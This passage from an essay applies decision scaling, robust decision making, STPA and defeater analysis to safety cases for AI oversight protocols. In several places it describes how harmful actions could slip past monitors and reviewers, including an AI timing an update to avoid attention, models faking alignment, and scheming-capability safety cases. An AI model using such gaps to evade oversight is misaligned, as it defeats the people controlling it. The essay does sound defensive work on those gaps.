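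Maendly and Schwarz summarise decision scaling as asking what breaks a system, and when. Their schematic example is a levee with three feet of freeboard, the margin between the water and the top of the levee. In a flood with a 1-in-200 chance in any year, the margin is adequate in 2030, 2040 and 2050 but inadequate in 2060 and 2070. The levee's owners don't need to rebuild it now, but they know when the work should be finished.

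### What changed in California

The California Department of Water Resources runs the State Water Project, a network of reservoirs and canals. Every two years it reports how much water the project can deliver, and local water agencies use the report in their own planning. From 2009, each report included a single scenario of conditions 20 years ahead, representing the middle of the range of climate projections. Meanwhile, the department had begun stress-testing the system with researchers at the University of Massachusetts, work that Schwarz, Ray and Arnold (2019) describe in *Decision Scaling Evaluation of Climate Risks to the State Water Project*. For the 2023 report, the department used a stress test to choose the scenarios, and it explains how in *Risk-Informed Future Climate Scenario Development for the State Water Project Delivery Capability* (2023).

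The department tested warming of 0 to 5°C and changes in annual precipitation from −25% to +25%. Its climate projections for 2043 covered a much smaller range, from 0.8 to 2.4°C of warming and from −3.6% to +8.2% in precipitation. It ran the stress test on simplified models because they were fast, and kept its detailed model for the few scenarios it selected. After comparing 11 measures of performance and consulting operators and customers, it chose the April-to-July flow of eight rivers, which has the advantage of not changing when regulations or operating rules do.

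Then the department fitted a probability distribution to the projections, drew 10,000 climates from it and ranked them by how well the system would perform in each. It called points in this ranking "levels of concern". At the 95th percentile, for example, the system would perform worse than in 95% of the sampled climates. Many combinations of warming and precipitation lead to the same performance, so the department picked the most likely combination for each level. It published three scenarios.

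| Level of concern | Warming by 2043 | Change in precipitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50th percentile | 1.5°C | +1.5% |
| 75th percentile | 1.7°C | +0.1% |
| 95th percentile | 1.8°C | −1.8% |

As in the Boston example, the damaging climate doesn't look extreme. The 95th percentile scenario is only 0.3°C warmer than the middle one and much cooler than the hottest projection, but it lowers the flow of the eight rivers by about 575,000 acre-feet (700 million cubic metres) from the baseline.

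Local agencies can now choose how cautious to be. An agency that depends heavily on the State Water Project can plan for the 95th percentile, while one with plenty of other sources may plan for the 50th. When they had only a single scenario from the middle of the range, they couldn't see how much worse conditions might get. Under the new projections, the project's supplies could fall by up to 23%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California water supplies will shrink over the next 20 years* (2024).

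Unlike Brown and colleagues, the department set no threshold between acceptable and unacceptable performance, and left each agency to decide what would count as failure. An oversight safety case would need a threshold, because its top claim depends on one. The projections also have more influence in California than in the Boston example. New projections would change the California scenarios themselves, whereas they would leave Boston's failing region where it is. The department can check the size of this effect by substituting any other distribution and repeating the ranking. It calls its percentages "quasi-probabilities" to distinguish them from the true probabilities, which it regards as unknown.

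Much of this was a compromise with the people who use the reports. They wanted scenarios in the same format as before, following the historical pattern of wet and dry years, so they could keep using their existing planning tools. Hundreds of stress-test results would have been of little use to them.

Deliveries also depend on things other than climate. Parts of the California Aqueduct sank by nearly three feet between 2013 and 2016, mainly because of groundwater pumping, and a sunken canal carries less water. The department leaves this lost capacity out of the studies in *The State Water Project Draft Delivery Capability Report 2025* (2025) because future sinking depends on how much groundwater people pump. It is working on applying its risk-informed method to the sinking in a separate programme.

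## How robust decision making finds the conditions under which a plan fails

Decision scaling works best when one or two climate statistics explain most of a system's performance, as mean inflow did for the Boston reservoirs. Planners often face more uncertainties. A water agency's plan might fail because of a drought, a late recycling plant, a jump in the price of imported water, or a combination nobody would have picked out in advance. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making (RDM) for plans like this. Analysts run a plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, then look for what the failures have in common.

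### Starting with the plan instead of a prediction

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls the usual approach "predict-then-act". Analysts assemble the evidence into a best estimate of the future and recommend the plan that works best in it. This is fine when the prediction is accurate and undisputed. Otherwise, people may argue over the projections and never get to the solutions, or trust the projections and choose a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

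In robust decision making (RDM), analysts start with a plan, often the current one, and look for the futures in which it would fail. This reverses the order of predict-then-act analysis, which starts with a prediction and ends with a recommended action. RDM also requires less of the computer model, which only has to calculate what follows from a given set of assumptions. It doesn't have to represent reality well enough to recommend an action, as it does in predict-then-act analysis.

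One of the RAND analysts' examples concerns a federal guarantee for insurers against very large losses from terrorist attacks, which the US Congress was debating whether to renew in 2007. Whether the guarantee would save taxpayers money depended partly on how much a future Congress would compensate property owners who had no insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed it would pay them nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would be costly. The RAND analysts varied 17 parameters over thousands of runs, with compensation ranging from 0 to 100% of uninsured losses. The level of compensation and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses best separated good outcomes from bad ones. The guarantee saved money over a very wide range of both. If the two agencies had assumed almost any level of compensation above zero, they would have reached the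 opposite conclusion.

Nobody had to agree on the likelihood of a large attack, because it was one axis of the chart. An assessor of an oversight protocol could treat the likelihood that an AI system misbehaves in the same way, and ask how high it would have to be before the protocol stopped being good enough. (The insurance model represented attacks by their frequency and size, though, so it had no terrorists who could look for a gap in the plan.)

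### The loop

In an RDM study, planners and the people affected by the plan first frame the decision together. *Developing Robust Strategies for Climate Change and Other Risks* (Groves, Fischbach and colleagues, 2014) has them sort their concerns into four categories, known as XLRM: uncertainties outside their control (X), levers they can pull (L), relationships that a model will represent (R), and metrics of success (M). For an oversight protocol, X might include the number of alerts per day, and L might include the number of reviewers. R would be a model of how alerts pass through review, and M would be the share of harmful actions that get through.

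The X box is also a list that someone has to write. The list from Colorado Springs Utilities, which supplies water to about 380,000 customers, included growing demand, legal limits on imported water, and brief outages, such as a transformer failure that stops the pumps or a wildfire that closes part of the system.

Next the analysts generate futures, each a different combination of values for the uncertain factors. Trying every combination soon takes a lot of computation, since six factors with three possible values each make 3⁶ = 729 futures. Analysts therefore often use a Latin hypercube sample, which covers the whole range of every factor with fewer futures. To build 50 futures, they take 50 evenly spread values of each factor, then randomly draw one value per factor for each future, using each value only once.

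The analysts spread the values evenly to include futures that a pessimist would expect as well as ones that an optimist would. They don't assume that the futures are equally likely. If they sampled in proportion to likelihood, everyone would first have to agree on the probabilities, and Groves and colleagues warn that such discussions can take a long time and even jeopardise acceptance of the analysis.

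The model then calculates how the plan performs in each future, and the analysts look for simple descriptions of the conditions under which it fails. Planners use these descriptions to revise the plan, run each version through all the futures, and compare how many failures it removes and what it costs. At this stage they can bring in their opinions about likelihood, and may decide that the conditions for failure are too improbable to be worth paying to avoid. If they can't agree, they can add monitoring to the plan and put off some decisions until they see how conditions develop. They then either adopt a plan or repeat the process.

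### Regret and satisficing

The analysts need a rule for what counts as a failure. One option is regret, the difference between how a plan performs in a given future and how the best available plan would have performed in it. For costs:

regret = cost of the plan in that future − cost of the cheapest plan in that future

The other is satisficing, which only requires the plan to meet a fixed threshold. A plan that costs less than the limit passes, even if another plan would have cost half as much.

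Suppose plan A costs $3 billion in a wet future and $5 billion in a dry one, while plan B costs $3.4 billion and $4.2 billion (made-up numbers). Plan A's regret is zero in the wet future and $0.8 billion in the dry one, while plan B's is $0.4 billion and zero. A planner who minimizes the largest regret chooses B. If the planner instead sets a cost limit of $4 billion, both plans pass in the wet future and fail in the dry one, so satisficing doesn't distinguish between them.

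An oversight safety case needs satisficing because its top claim is that harm will stay below a given level. A protocol can have zero regret and still be unsafe if every alternative is worse. Regret is more useful to a developer choosing between protocols. Planners who use satisficing usually prefer the plan that meets the threshold in the most futures, a rule some philosophers have criticised.

### Scenario discovery

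The runs produce a large table in which each row is one future, with a value for every uncertain factor and a record of whether the plan failed. Scenario discovery is a statistical search of this table for simple descriptions of the futures in which the plan fails. Analysts often use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999.

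PRIM looks for a "box", meaning a range of values for one or more factors in which failures are concentrated. It starts with a box that holds all the cases. It then tests cutting a thin slice, typically around 5% of the cases, off either end of each factor's range. For each possible cut, it calculates the share of failures among the remaining cases, and it makes the cut that raises this share the most. It repeats this on the smaller box until few cases are left. The method is "patient" because each slice is so thin that one poor cut has little effect on the final box.

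This produces a whole series of boxes, and the analyst has to choose one. Two fractions help:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all cases inside the box

The first box has 100% coverage, and its density is the plan's overall failure rate. As PRIM peels away slices, density tends to rise and coverage to fall.

Groves and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary water utility that wants its reservoir to be more than 75% full at least 90% of the time. It considers 20 futures that differ in climate, demand from existing customers, and the size of a contract with a new wholesale customer. In their table of results, the utility misses its goal in eight of these futures. The table below builds up their chosen box one restriction at a time, though PRIM would reach it through smaller cuts.

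| Box | Cases inside | Failures inside | Density | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All futures | 20 | 8 | 40% | 100% |
| Medium or large contract | 17 | 8 | 47% | 100% |
| Also a warmer, drier climate | 8 | 5 | 63% | 63% |
| Also demand of at least 95 million gallons a day | 5 | 4 | 80% | 50% |

(Groves and colleagues give the final coverage as 4/7, or 57%, but that appears to be a miscount, since their own results show eight failures.)

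The first restriction excludes no failures, because the utility meets its goal in all three futures with a small contract. The other two exclude some failures along with the successes. The mathematics doesn't determine when to stop adding restrictions. Someone who wants a reliable warning might choose the last box, while someone more worried about missing a failure might prefer a bigger one.

The last box misses four failures. Two of them have a large contract and demand of at least 115 million gallons a day, but don't have one of the drier climates. An analyst can set aside the cases already in a box and run PRIM again, and a second box around these two would raise the combined coverage to 6/8, or 75%. With only two cases in it, the second box could easily be the result of chance.

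A box must also be easy to interpret. Lempert (2016) tells analysts to maximise coverage, density and interpretability, and shows how the trade-off between coverage and density changes with the number of factors in the box. A box with nine restrictions might have a high density, but planners would struggle to discuss it or watch for it, and some of the restrictions might only reflect accidents of the sample. In the imaginary utility's case, leaving out the size of the contract gives a simpler box with the same coverage and a density of 4/6, or 67%. The utility may want to keep the contract anyway, since it can presumably turn down a large one.

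Coverage is a share of the failures that the model produced, so it does not measure list completeness. If nobody put burst pipes in the X box, no run fails because of a burst pipe, and coverage can be 100% even though the planners have learned nothing about pipes.

### The Inland Empire's water plan

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency treats wastewater and sells imported water wholesale in western San Bernardino County, California. It serves about 875,000 people, according to its *Climate Change Action Plan* (2019). In 2005 it got just over half its water from local groundwater, a third from imports and about 1% from recycling. That year it planned to use 75% more groundwater and more than six times as much recycled water by 2025. The agency was confident the plan would work in the climate of the past, but it hadn't considered climate change.

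Knopman, Lempert and colleagues (2008) examined the plan as part of a multiyear study of how California's water agencies might respond to an uncertain climate. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) summarises the work. Researchers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research combined 21 global climate models into projections for the region. In these projections, average summer temperatures rise by 0.1 to 2°C by 2030, and winter precipitation changes by anything from +10% to −20%, with a fall more likely than a rise. The researchers turned these ranges into hundreds of artificial sequences of monthly weather and fed these into a model of the region's water supply. Other uncertain factors included how soon the agency would reach its recycling and groundwater goals, how much rain would percolate into the aquifer, how much water new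 housing would use, and how far climate change would reduce imports.

The plan did well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter, so the researchers concentrated on 200 futures in which precipitation declined. They added the cost of supplying water over 35 years to the cost of any shortages, which they priced at about two and a half times the current cost of imports. They used a satisficing measure, counting a future as a failure if the total exceeded $3.75 billion, 20% more than the agency would pay if all its planning assumptions held. In one of the failures, the total was $5.3 billion, including $1.9 billion for shortages.

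The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures. Scenario discovery picked out a combination of three conditions:

- precipitation falls by 10% or more
- the share of it that percolates into the aquifer falls by 3% or more
- climate change reduces imports by more than expected

Drought, poor percolation and a cut in imports might each have appeared on a list of threats, but their combination is harder to guess. A plan tested against each one separately could have passed all three tests and still failed when they occurred together.

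Lempert and colleagues go further, writing that the plan should do reasonably well unless all three conditions occur together. That seems too strong. If the three conditions accounted for every failure, they would have to hold together in nearly 120 of the 200 futures, which is a lot for a combination of three. RAND describes high costs as likely when all three hold, which suggests a fairly high density. Neither summary gives a figure for density or coverage, though, so the box is useful as a warning sign but doesn't show how safe the plan is outside it. Likewise, if a safety case for an oversight protocol describes the breaking conditions with a box of low or unknown coverage, it doesn't establish that everything outside the box is acceptable.

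The researchers then compared the original plan with eight alternatives. Four added new measures immediately and never changed afterwards. The other four were adaptive: the agency would check its supply reserves every five years and, if they fell below a set level, use water more efficiently and capture more storm water. In *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change* (2010), Lempert and Groves call adaptive strategies an obvious solution in principle, since nobody knows exactly when climate change will disrupt supplies or by how much.

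Making the original plan adaptive cut the number of failures from about 120 to 30, even though the agency would do nothing different at the start. Adopting every measure immediately removed almost all of them. The agency chose an adaptive plan that also expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water for dry years, which left 25 failures. (That isn't a 12.5% chance of failure, since nobody had estimated how likely the 200 futures were.)

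The agency didn't adopt every measure at once because doing so might have taken up a lot of staff time and political goodwill. Acting sooner would have reduced the risk and also saved money, because the agency expected local water to become cheaper than imports. By 2008 the agency was using the results to explain its plan to partner agencies and to argue for more ambitious measures. Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped to win over ratepayers who doubted climate change, although RAND is judging its own work here.

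The adaptive plans work only if failures develop slowly. Water reserves decline over years, so a check every five years can catch the problem in time. A developer could make an oversight protocol adaptive in the same way, for instance by adding reviewers whenever the backlog of alerts passes a limit. This would help only if the backlog grew more slowly than the developer could respond.

### How it differs from decision scaling

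*Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* classes both RDM and decision scaling as methods that explore a model to design adaptive and robust plans. Both start from a plan's failures, and planners can combine them. For example, Ray and Brown recommend scenario discovery for stress tests in which several conditions vary.

Decision scaling and RDM differ most in how many uncertainties they handle. Decision scaling is meant to reduce the problem to a few climate statistics, and its typical result is a map. The map for California in Arnold, Singh and Shipman (2025) has only two axes, temperature and precipitation. The insurance study has 17 parameters, too many to map this way. RDM finds the two or three factors that matter most, and the resulting box describes the failing region only roughly.

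RDM also usually compares several plans and uses their failures to design new ones. Decision scaling can compare designs, as in the Kenyan study of six reservoir sizes, but its simplest form tests a single system. Weighing the failures against climate projections is a standard step in decision scaling, whereas probabilities are optional in RDM. Planners using RDM can apply probabilities during the final comparison, or ask what they would have to believe to prefer one plan to another.

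The Inland Empire study was less thorough than decision scaling in one respect. It limited its weather sequences to the range of the 21 climate models from the start, so it couldn't have found a failure just outside that range. Brown and colleagues leave the projections until last to avoid this problem. RDM doesn't require this limit, so the analysts could have sampled a wider range.

RDM looks like the closer fit for an oversight protocol. The protocol's performance probably depends on many conditions, including the workload, the reviewers, the monitors and the AI system, and nobody has a set of projections to compare with the results.

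### Later work

More recent studies use the same basic loop on a larger scale and with more attention to what planners should watch for. Miro's *Identifying and Planning for Vulnerabilities in the San Bernardino Valley* (2022) tests another Californian district's plans across 1,872 futures. The researchers looked for the district's main vulnerabilities, checked whether new local supplies and lower demand would close the gaps, and identified "signposts", observable signs that demand might outgrow supply or that the plan might need to change. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes a stress test, completed in early 2020, of a much larger wholesaler's long-term plan. The researchers used the results to outline a monitoring system for deciding when to adapt the plan.

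In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) still presents RDM as a way to make better decisions without better predictions. He applies it to a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies for reducing greenhouse gas emissions, and uses the example to discuss agent-based models, which simulate separate actors who respond to their circumstances. A model of an oversight protocol would need a similar approach, because an AI system and the people reviewing its work may both respond to changes in the protocol.

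## The case for starting from breaking conditions

People who favour vulnerability-first assessment want to begin with the oversight protocol because they can examine it now. The monitors, review queue and stop rules exist, at least as designs, so an assessor can try them out. The AI system that might work against them in two years probably doesn't exist yet. Water planners are in much the same position, since they can run a model of a reservoir but can't observe the climate of 2070.

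### Why inspect the protocol first

Johnston, who gave the earlier example of the thieves and the bad lock, trusts vulnerability assessments more than threat assessments because they require less speculation. Threat assessors have to guess about people who may not exist, and about what those people want and can do, while vulnerability assessors can try the lock. Johnston also thinks that mistakes about threats tend to do less harm than mistakes about vulnerabilities. A good lock fitted against vandals also keeps out thieves, but guards who predicted the thieves and missed the bad lock gain very little from their prediction.

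William Young and Nancy Leveson make a related argument about computer security in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014). They think security teams concentrate too much on tactics for beating particular attackers, and should start by deciding which losses the organisation can't accept. The team then identifies the system states that could lead to those losses and designs the system to avoid those states. This approach focuses on what the organisation can change, since it has little control over who attacks it.

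One example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The loss was the damage to the centrifuges, and the dangerous state was a centrifuge spinning too fast. An engineer could have identified that state without knowing about Stuxnet, and could have fitted a separate device to limit the speed. The same device would help against a software bug or an operator's mistake.

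Many strategies may also depend on the same few conditions. A harmful action gets past monitoring and review only if no monitor flags it, nobody looks at the flag in time, a reviewer approves it, or someone orders a stop that doesn't take effect. Every strategy an adversary uses to get past them has to bring about at least one of these four conditions.

That list is complete partly because it is vague. The condition "nobody looks in time" quickly leads to something measurable, such as how many alerts a reviewer can read in a day. But "no monitor flags it" only restates the problem, because testing a monitor requires descriptions of harmful actions, which come from a threat model. The argument is therefore strong for failures of capacity and timing, but much weaker for failures to recognise harm.

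### From losses to causes with STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for working back from losses to their causes. Engineers use it in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its four stages. A hypothetical company can illustrate them. Its AI system writes updates for software on millions of customers' computers, a monitor scores each update, and human reviewers can hold any that look suspicious.

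The analysts first list the losses, such as customers' computers no longer working, and then the hazards that could lead to them, such as the release of an update that nobody has properly checked. Negating a hazard gives a constraint the system must satisfy, in this case that no update is released until somebody has properly checked it.

In the second stage they draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom. Reviewers issue holds, and the release software installs every update that isn't on hold. The drawing also shows the feedback each controller receives, so it shows if reviewers never find out whether a hold took effect.

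In the third stage, analysts ask how each command could lead to a hazard. The table applies STPA's four standard answers to the reviewers' holds.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody gives it | No reviewer holds a faulty update |
| Giving it causes the hazard | A hold blocks a repair to the monitor, and later updates go out unchecked |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The hold arrives after installation has begun |
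| It lasts too long or not long enough | The hold expires overnight, before anyone has checked the update |

The analysts don't yet ask why any of this would happen, or whether a safeguard already prevents it. In the fourth stage, they look for causes. A hold might come too late because the alert was behind 300 others, two reviewers each thought the other was dealing with it, a clock was wrong, or the AI system submitted the update on a public holiday to avoid attention. Only the last cause involves an adversary. The company can deal with all four by changing the release software so that nothing installs without a reviewer's approval, but this doesn't help if a reviewer reads a harmful update and approves it.

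Mylius applied STPA to frontier AI, starting from an existing threat model, and found that it could identify causes that less structured methods may miss. AI developers' published frameworks mentioned using workshops, expert discussions and forecasting to identify hazards, but Mylius found no description of a systematic method in them.

STPA doesn't require a large team. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of one of the company's services. They found defects and concluded that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. They made this judgement in hindsight and about ordinary reliability, so it is only modest evidence that STPA would help with AI oversight. The lack of a good model of the AI system itself is a bigger obstacle to using STPA for oversight than team size.

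### Layers that fail together

Developers don't expect any single safeguard to catch everything, so they use several. Suppose a protocol has three layers, and each misses 10% of harmful actions. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the layers always fail together, their combined miss rate is 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing. Testing each layer separately gives a miss rate of 10% whether or not the layers fail together.

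Real layers are probably somewhere in between, and even a rare shared failure matters a lot. Suppose that for 2% of the time some condition, such as a surge in work, makes all three layers miss everything, and that they fail independently the rest of the time. For each layer still to miss 10% overall, it must miss about 8.2% in normal conditions. If harmful actions are spread evenly over time, the share that gets past all three is now

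0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.021

That is about 2%, roughly twenty times the figure for independent layers, and nearly all of it comes from the surges. A developer could spend a long time improving each layer's performance in normal conditions and hardly change the total. Looking for the condition that the layers share would be a better use of the time. (All these numbers are made up.)

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) compare seven AI safety techniques against seven failure modes to look for failures the techniques share. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. This definition is close to that of a breaking condition.

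Three of the techniques are relatively cheap and fit easily into current training methods. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI model, and the third has a weaker system supervise a stronger one. According to Dung and Mai, these three share five of the seven failure modes:

- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps
- models learn early in training to pretend to share their developers' aims
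- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely
- judging an answer isn't much easier than producing it
- models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways

A developer using all three therefore has less protection than the number of techniques suggests. Two others look more complementary: debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, the only failure mode that both clearly have is dangerous generalisation, which affects six of the seven techniques.

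Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reached these verdicts by argument and didn't measure how often any two techniques fail together. They are also inconsistent about a technique called iterated amplification, which they list as safe from deception and collusion in their table but describe as possibly prone to both in the text. They leave out monitoring, so their results don't carry over directly to an oversight protocol, but the question of whether safeguards fail together still applies. Two monitors built from the same AI model may overlook the same things, and a monitor and a reviewer who both rely on one activity log will both go wrong if the log is wrong.

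Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable technique can be more useful than a more reliable one if its failures differ from those of the techniques already in use. Suppose an existing monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. Adding a second monitor that misses 5%, all of which the first also misses, leaves 5% undetected. Adding one that misses 30%, independently of the first, leaves 3%.

### Removing reasons for doubt

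An assessor can look for weak points in the safety case as well as in the protocol. A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a claim or an inference in a safety case. Suppose the claim is that reviewers read every serious alert within an hour, and the evidence is last month's log. A record of an alert that waited six hours would contradict the claim. A faulty clock in the logging software would undermine the evidence. If the log is accurate but the workload is about to double, the claim no longer follows from the evidence.

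In eliminative argumentation, people making a safety case list the reasons they can think of to doubt it, called defeaters, and become more confident as they rule them out. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, who developed the approach at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrate it with a light switch. Someone can be confident that the light will come on because it always has before. They can also check that the bulb works, that there is power and that the wiring is sound, even if they have never used the switch. Checks of this kind are useful in AI oversight, where there is little past performance to rely on.

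Counting defeaters is a crude measure because removing nine trivial ones doesn't make up for leaving one serious one, and the count leaves out any that nobody thought of. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports an attempt to quantify confidence in an argument that an AI model couldn't contribute to cyber misuse. This proved difficult, but the attempt can improve a safety case. The paper also proposes a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. Finding more defeaters depends partly on how much work goes into the search, and *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) discusses using large language models to generate them.

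*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) looked for defeaters in a safety case that Google DeepMind had published. The safety case's top claim was that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of its own circumstances) to do this. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

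Six reviewers of the safety case set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' natural bias towards their own argument. They took this approach from Leveson. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They read it separately before discussing it, to avoid groupthink. Later, two of them went through every step of the argument, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work.

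They found no adequate support for the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a bad change reached an important system without any need for stealth, and the ordinary controls didn't stop it.

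The second example is weaker than the first. The reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident, and Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. Companies also make many routine changes without a disaster. The two accidents therefore show that severe harm is possible without stealth, but not that an AI system could cause it whenever it tried. That possibility is still enough to refute a claim that stealth is necessary.

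The reviewers thought DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on the tasks tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the relevant abilities in actual use. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case doesn't justify deployment. In the one about human oversight, they object that DeepMind didn't specify what the oversight consisted of. They add that AI systems may produce more work than people can check, and that overseers under time pressure may trust automated results too much or stop paying attention to alerts.

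DeepMind had itself listed some defeaters, but hadn't estimated the risks they left or explained why those risks were acceptable. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and making its structure unusually clear. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision.

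### Accidents, growth and design

The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures involved no adversary. A careful threat list can include accidents, but a list of adversary strategies tends to leave them out. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind's safety case was meant to cover harm from mistakes. They also describe a slower route to harm, in which staff rely more and more on an AI system and the company's safety controls weaken. A later model could then exploit weaknesses that no earlier model had deliberately created.

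Growth can have a similar effect. Suppose a protocol produces 50 alerts a day, the number of alerts doubles every four months, and reviewers can read 200 a day. The reviewers reach their limit after eight months, even if every AI system behaves exactly as it did at the start. The developer can predict roughly when this will happen, much as the owners of the Californian levee know when they will need more freeboard.

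A developer's tests can also become outdated as its models advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations, along with a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the remaining ones to be low in severity.

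Breaking conditions are easier to deal with while the protocol is still being designed. Feakins and colleagues want safety work to start well before deployment. They warn that a safety case can otherwise become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves decisions already made. In the practice they recommend, engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they make it less likely or less harmful, record what they did, and have a named person decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

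Eliminating the risk from the growing review queue might mean preventing the AI system from starting new work while the queue is full, whereas hiring reviewers would only reduce the risk. The developer can choose between these at the design stage without knowing which AI system will eventually use the protocol. Although Feakins and colleagues don't argue specifically for starting from breaking conditions, they object to dividing a safety case into separate parts, such as one for the first stage of training, because decisions at different stages affect one another. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) also sets out a whole-system approach.

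### Watching for known conditions

A developer that has found a breaking condition but can't remove it can at least watch for it. Counting unread alerts, for instance, is much easier than telling whether an AI system is planning something. Barrett and colleagues want developers to state in a safety case what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They think this matters especially for AI because developers are trying to build some of the abilities that DeepMind's argument requires a model to lack.

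OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 include two rules of this kind, according to Bu. One of them automatically pauses a training run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. It works the same way whether the person on duty is ill, asleep, overwhelmed or being deliberately distracted. It depends on a monitor raising the alert, so it can't help with harmful behaviour that no monitor recognises.

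The other rule covers the safety case itself. If someone discovers a new problem that might invalidate it, such as a security flaw, OpenAI must immediately begin its plan to pause all affected training runs. It doesn't have to wait until it knows who could exploit the flaw or whether anyone would. This is probably the clearest use of vulnerability-first reasoning in the guidelines.

OpenAI also uses the dissenting report described earlier to try to find such problems before a run starts or continues. Its author independently assesses the risk, and the training team must respond. The documents then go to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can see the safety case, and auditors must have enough access to check its claims.

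A dissenting report is similar to a search for defeaters, but its author works for the same company and may share some of the team's assumptions. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case were more independent but had less access to internal documents. OpenAI published its guidelines while still introducing them, and expected to revise them. It acknowledges that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

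## The case for combining them, worked through on one example

To combine the two approaches, assessors first find the failing region. They then use what they know about threats to judge which parts of it an adversary could reach, which parts ordinary growth or bad luck could reach, and how soon.

Computer security has a precedent for this. NIST's *Special Publication 800-30*, a 2012 guide from the US standards agency to assessing risks in information systems, describes three places to start: threats, vulnerabilities, and the assets or impacts that an organisation cares about. All three lead through the same set of factors in a different order, so in principle they should give the same answer. In practice, NIST warns, the starting point can bias the results so that some risks never come up, and a second pass from another starting point can make the analysis more rigorous. (It gives no figure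 for how many extra risks a second pass finds.)

In the combined order, assessors ask how each threat would move the protocol towards the failing region, and several threats can move it the same way. They could instead match each threat to a vulnerability, but NIST advises against relying on such pairs, partly because threats and vulnerabilities don't map one-to-one, as Johnston also points out. Matching also tends to determine how finely analysts divide up the threats, whether or not that level of detail is useful.

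### Decision scaling as a combination

Decision scaling already combines the two in this way. In the Kenyan reservoir study, Taner and colleagues gave each simulated climate a likelihood based on its statistical distance from the climate projections. They compared the six reservoir sizes using expected regret, satisficing, and conditional value-at-risk, which is the average result in the worst few per cent of cases. A failure in a climate far from every projection therefore counts for less than a failure in a climate near the middle of the projections.

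For an oversight protocol, threat models would replace the projections, and analysts would ask whether anything could bring this condition about, and when, rather than how likely a particular climate is. In NIST's guide, analysts estimate the likelihood of an accident from past records and other data, but for an adversary they usually consider intent, capability and targeting. In a safety case for an oversight protocol, developers already assume the intent, which leaves capability and targeting, and they can at least partly test both.

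In decision scaling, the projections affect how much planners worry about a failure on the map, but they can't add a new kind of failure to it. This is reasonable if the planners have already included everything that matters to the reservoir, but riskier for an oversight protocol, where a threat may depend on something nobody put in the model. Assessors therefore have to be able to use the threat list to change the stress test as well as interpret it.

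The nearest proposal in AI governance concerns company policies. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision making as an alternative to policies that depend on contested forecasts. It also proposes a registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for responding to a set of crisis scenarios. Organisations that disagree about how likely a crisis is could still tell one another how they would respond to it. The proposal is mostly about what happens after prevention fails, so it doesn't show how to assess a protocol.

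### Choosing which failures to examine

A stress test can produce thousands of failures, too many for assessors to work out who might cause each one, so they have to pick a few. If they pick the worst, they may get several versions of the same problem.

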